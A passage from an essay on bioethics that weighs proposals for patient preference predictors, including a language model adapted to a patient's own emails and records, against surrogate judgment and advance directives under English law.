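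Co-reasoning also faces a general objection to personalised advisers. Lang quotes the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who argues that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". When the woman wonders whether to stay close to her brother, she may be making up her mind rather than trying to discover a fact about herself, and a prediction can't do that for her. Lang replies that the objection defeats only advisers that dictate an answer, since co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user, but this reply depends on the user being able to take part.

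### When the person can't answer

Doctors treating an unconscious patient often have to ask her relatives what she would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices correctly 68% of the time. The studies mostly used imagined illnesses, and researchers checked the predictions against the answers of the patients, who could still speak for themselves.

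In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". It would estimate a patient's wishes from the survey answers of people who resembled her in age, sex and other characteristics. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version. They would adapt a language model to the patient's own writings, such as emails and social media posts, along with material such as her medical records. The model would then estimate what she would choose, to help the people making the decision. They argued that such a predictor was feasible and ethically desirable, but they hadn't built one.

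Critics have long objected that the original predictor treats the patient as a member of a group. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that this is like deciding a court case on statistics alone. If 80% of women a patient's age would refuse a ventilator, that may be a good reason to bet that she would too, but it seems the wrong kind of reason to withhold one from her. The personalised version partly avoids this problem because it would use her own writing.

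But her own writings have the same problems as other unguarded talk. People rarely write to friends about specific treatments such as ventilators. After visiting an aunt in a nursing home, she might have written to her sister, "Shoot me if I ever end up like that." She may have meant it, or she may have been upset and looking for sympathy, and she can no longer say which. She also wrote it while healthy, and people who become seriously ill or disabled sometimes find more to value in their lives than they expected.

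Queloz's objection applies here too, because a correct prediction of her choice still isn't her choice. A defender of the predictor can reply that she is unable to choose, and that a relative who says what she would have wanted is also predicting. The case for the predictor is strongest when the patient has no relatives or her relatives disagree. The reply is weaker when she has named someone to decide for her. She may have chosen her daughter because she trusts her daughter's judgment and wants her family to settle it together, even if software would guess her preferences correctly more often.

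Researchers would also struggle to show that the predictor works. They can compare its predictions with the answers of people who can still speak, as in the studies of relatives. But it would be used for patients who can't, and nobody can check what an unconscious patient wants now. A model that did well with healthy volunteers might only be predicting what healthy people imagine they would want if they were ill.

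An advance directive, in which a person sets out what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide, should rank above any such prediction. She wrote it for this situation and knew that doctors would act on it. In England and Wales, a valid refusal of treatment binds doctors if it covers the circumstances. If it refuses life-sustaining treatment, she must have put it in writing, signed it in front of a witness and stated that it applies even if her life is at risk. An email to her sister lacks these safeguards. The predictor is more useful where the directive is vague or doesn't cover the situation, which is common because nobody can foresee every illness.

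A directive isn't always a good description of what someone wants. In 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues reported a trial with 401 older patients and the people they had chosen to decide for them. Reading or discussing a patient's directive didn't make these surrogates better at predicting the patient's choices. So the main reason to follow a directive is that the patient had the authority to make the decision, much as the woman has authority over her own calendar.

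That authority can lapse if her life changes. English law sets aside an advance refusal if the person has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with it. In 2003, before that law existed, an English judge heard the case of a young woman who had signed a refusal of blood transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness. Her father testified that she had since become engaged to a Muslim man, promised to return to Islam and stopped attending the Witnesses' meetings. The judge decided that the refusal no longer applied.

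A few doubtful emails wouldn't be evidence of that kind. If a prediction conflicted with her directive, the doctors would have a reason to ask her family whether something had changed, but not to set the directive aside. Patients also differ in how strictly they want their instructions followed. When Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients in 1992, 39% said their surrogates should have no leeway to override a directive, and 31% said they should have complete leeway. The form could let her say how much leeway she wants to give, and whether a prediction based on her private messages may ever count against what she has signed.
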